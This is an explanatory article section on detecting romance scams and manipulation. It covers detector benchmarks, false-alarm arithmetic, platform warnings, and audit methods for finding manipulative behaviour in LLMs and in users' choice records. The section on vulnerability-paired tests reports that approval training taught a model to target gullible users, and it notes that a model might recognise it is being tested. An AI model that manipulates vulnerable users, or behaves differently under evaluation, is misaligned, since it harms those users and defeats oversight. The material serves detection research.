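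In a test on 83 real romance-fraud conversations with a median length of 469 messages, judging each message separately caught about 7% of the scams. Reading only the last six messages caught 48%, and reading the whole transcript at once caught 98%. A system that kept a running summary caught all 83, and its first warning came after a median of six messages.

The collection contained no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also have achieved that perfect score. The fraudsters also posed as military officers, doctors and celebrities, and a message from a celebrity to a stranger is suspicious from the start.

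A second test did include honest conversations. The system caught 98.4% of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 2.7% of 150 ordinary conversations. Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harmless conversations that began like scams, for example with a real bank alert or a text to a wrong number. The system flagged 6.6% of these, including two of the ten wrong-number exchanges.

The false-alarm rate could be much higher for real friendships, because the 150 ordinary conversations had a median length of eight messages. A detector that checks every five messages would run about 94 checks over a 469-message conversation. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 9% of honest conversations of that length would trigger at least one.

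A warning should ideally come just before the scammer asks for money. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict that moment, using 11,573 conversations that LLMs reconstructed from reports to the Better Business Bureau. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, four LLMs without special training scored between 63 and 70. A rule based only on the number of turns so far scored 78, and the best model trained on the conversations scored 83.

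With thresholds set to a 10% false-positive rate, the methods gave between 1.3 and 2.0 turns of warning. That may be longer than it sounds, because victims summarise weeks of chat in a few sentences, so one reconstructed turn can cover several days. The LLMs were not the strongest available, so newer ones might do better. But Sun and colleagues show that recognising a scam is easier than predicting its next stage.

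Other systems also try to use context. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assign messages to the stages in Whitty's model of romance fraud. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a detector for customer-service calls and chats that does not classify a conversation until the customer mentions something diagnostic. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but the customer may already have paid by the time the detector flags a scam.

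### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 99% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 scams and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

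In general, if p is the share of conversations that are scams, s the share of scams caught and f the share of honest conversations flagged:

share of alarms that are correct = ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

The table combines invented scam rates with several levels of accuracy, including those that Adnan and colleagues measured.

| Scams among conversations checked | Scams caught | Honest conversations flagged | Alarms that are correct |
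| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.4% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.4% | 6.6% | 13% |

Catching the last 1% of scams would hardly change these figures. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as does checking conversations where scams are more common, such as those with strangers who have started talking about investments. A bank that checks large transfers to new recipients probably sees a higher share of scams than a messaging app. But by the time a victim makes the transfer, she may trust the scammer more than the bank.

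A second detector can also help reduce false alarms. If two detectors each flagged 1% of honest conversations and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 0.01%. In practice, both would probably flag some of the same honest conversations, such as a harmless wrong-number chat that drags on.

The accuracy an alarm needs depends on what it triggers. A brief warning may be worthwhile even if it is usually wrong, because ignoring it takes a few seconds and a scam can cost someone their savings. But people would learn to dismiss these warnings if they saw too many. Freezing a transfer or closing an account requires much stronger evidence.

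### Warnings already in use

Google and Meta provide scam warnings, but neither has published how many scams its warnings catch or how often they are wrong. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that scam detection in its messaging app now covers more than 20 countries. An on-device AI model also checks for the gradual patterns of romance-baiting on some newer phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A similar feature for phone calls is off by default, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that it is "not 100% accurate".

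*How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025) describes a survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the previous week. This doesn't show that Google's warnings work, because scammers may target the two groups differently, some people don't recognise scam texts, and filters that block known spam may explain any real difference.

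Meta (2026) announced that Messenger would warn people in more countries when a chat with a new contact resembled a common scam, and offer to have an AI review recent messages. The company also removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out the ads Meta never found, so it is of little use for estimating how many got through.

A staggered release would allow a much better test. A company could randomly choose which users got the warnings first, then compare how much money the two groups lost. Because large losses are rare, the trial might need millions of people, but these companies have that many users. The trial would also show whether people act on a warning about someone they love.

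Privacy limits what the warnings can cover. End-to-end encryption lets only the devices in a conversation read its messages, so the platform can't scan them on its own servers. A phone can still check messages after decrypting them. According to The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook*, Messenger checks messages on the phone first and sends them to Meta only if the user agrees to a further review. That review takes the messages outside the encryption, and the other person in the conversation, who may be innocent, has no say in it.

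The Stack reports that Google's feature analyses only conversations with people who aren't already in the user's contacts. This limit protects most private conversations and probably avoids many false alarms, but it works poorly for romance-baiting, where the scammer spends weeks becoming someone the victim knows.

### Patterns in the operator's account

The company behind an LLM may see patterns that no single victim can. Someone who pastes in a chat history and asks for an affectionate reply might be shy or writing in a second language, but an account that does this for 20 people, posing as the same invented beautician each time, is more suspicious. Gressel and colleagues also heard that some scam managers give workers libraries of prompts, so identical instructions might appear across many accounts.

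This kind of evidence accumulates. Suppose each conversation has features that are twice as common in scams as in honest use, and one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer. One such conversation raises the probability of a scam from 0.01% to 0.02%. If each conversation provides independent evidence, ten raise it to 9% and 20 to 99%. That assumption overstates the evidence, because a dating coach or a translator would produce the same innocent pattern with every client. A reviewer would still need to look for something more specific, such as contradictory life stories or an investment that appears in every chat.

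OpenAI's ban on the group in Cambodia shows that a developer can find such accounts, but not what share it finds.

Social media companies can also look for patterns, without necessarily reading messages. The median scammer account that Chatterbox talked to was 60 days old, followed 304 accounts and had 18 followers, but many honest newcomers look like that. Contacting hundreds of strangers and then dropping most of them would be a stronger sign. Meta says it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, but doesn't report how many of its removals were mistakes.

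### Changing only the user's apparent vulnerability

If the LLM is the manipulator, as in the simulations where training for approval taught a model to target gullible users, developers can test it directly. They can write pairs of conversations that are identical except for signs of vulnerability. In one version, a user of a companion app mentions plans with friends before saying goodnight. In the other, she mentions that she has nobody else to talk to. They then generate many replies to each version and have judges count the ones that pressure her to stay, without knowing which version each reply came from.

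If the model pressures 1% of independent users and 5% of vulnerable ones, about 285 replies to each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for comparing two response rates. A test on typical users would need far more replies. If 2% of them were vulnerable, the model would pressure 1.08% of users overall, and distinguishing it from a model that pressures 1% of everyone would take about 250,000 replies from each model.

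A difference between the two versions doesn't prove manipulation, because a good assistant should treat a lonely person differently, perhaps by being gentler or suggesting that she call a friend. The judges therefore have to decide whether the change serves the user or works against her. Developers also have to guess which signs of vulnerability matter. A model might respond to debt or grief and ignore loneliness, but each extra trait tested adds another chance of a false positive.

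The same method can test for feedback within a conversation. Developers could change only the user's latest reply, to express either agreement or doubt. If doubt reliably led the model to invent evidence or make the user feel guilty, that would reveal a manipulative response to resistance. A test with one reply would miss tactics that develop over weeks, and a capable model might realise it was being tested. But these comparisons are inexpensive to run and put no real user under pressure.

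### Traces in the user's choices

Manipulation might also leave traces in what people do, even if nobody can inspect the system that influenced them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to find such traces in records of choices and rewards. They studied the two-button game and the symbol game, which used adversaries trained with reinforcement learning to steer people.

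The method begins by fitting a small recurrent network to the records, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did to build their simulated player. Such networks can capture patterns that a researcher hasn't specified in advance, which is why Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, describe them as more flexible than classical models of learning. George and colleagues used a network with four hidden units, the size that performed best in all 25 rounds of their model comparison.

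The next step is to find where the network settles. If it is fed the same event repeatedly, such as choosing the first button and getting no reward, its predicted preference shifts for a while and then stops changing. The point where it stops is called a fixed point, and it is an attractor if nearby states also move towards it.

In the two-button game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one (p < 0.001). These values are log-odds. If they refer to choosing the same button again, the probability rose from 44% to 75%, so people who would normally tend to switch after an unrewarded choice tended to repeat it instead. In the symbol game, one attractor changed from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013), and another split into several unstable points (p = 0.007).

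To audit a real system, George and colleagues would fit the network to each user's records, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed points fall outside the normal range. They also report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it (r = −0.60). Such predictions could help protect susceptible users, but would be just as useful to a manipulator.

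The prediction may also be weaker than it looks. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, people who start low have more room to rise, and random error in the starting value exaggerates the effect. Even if starting values were unrelated to final values, a graph of change against starting value would have a slope of −1, and the reported slope is −0.86.

The bigger limitation is that both tasks consist of many quick, simple choices with few options. A shopping app might have suitable records, but a conversation has no obvious equivalent of an unrewarded button press. An unusual fixed point also wouldn't show who or what had caused it, since a generous loyalty scheme or a new hobby could change someone's choices too. An auditor who had the reward schedule could look for manipulation there instead of inferring it from users' behaviour.

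### Honest people adapt too

Adapting to someone is not suspicious in itself. Good salespeople change their pitch when they notice hesitation, and friends choose their words with each other's worries in mind. A detector based only on responsiveness would flag good listeners as manipulators.

A better signal would be responsiveness combined with deception or harm. A salesperson can usually admit that she wants to make a sale and still make it, but a romance scammer has to hide his aim. Software can't observe that aim, but it can sometimes check facts. When Adnan and colleagues removed the part of their system that verified links, contact details and claimed brands, it caught just as many scams but wrongly flagged 10 of the 150 ordinary conversations instead of 4. The numbers are small, and a romance scammer may go weeks without naming a company or website that software could check. The investment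 platform may be the first thing he mentions that can be verified, so that is a good time to check.
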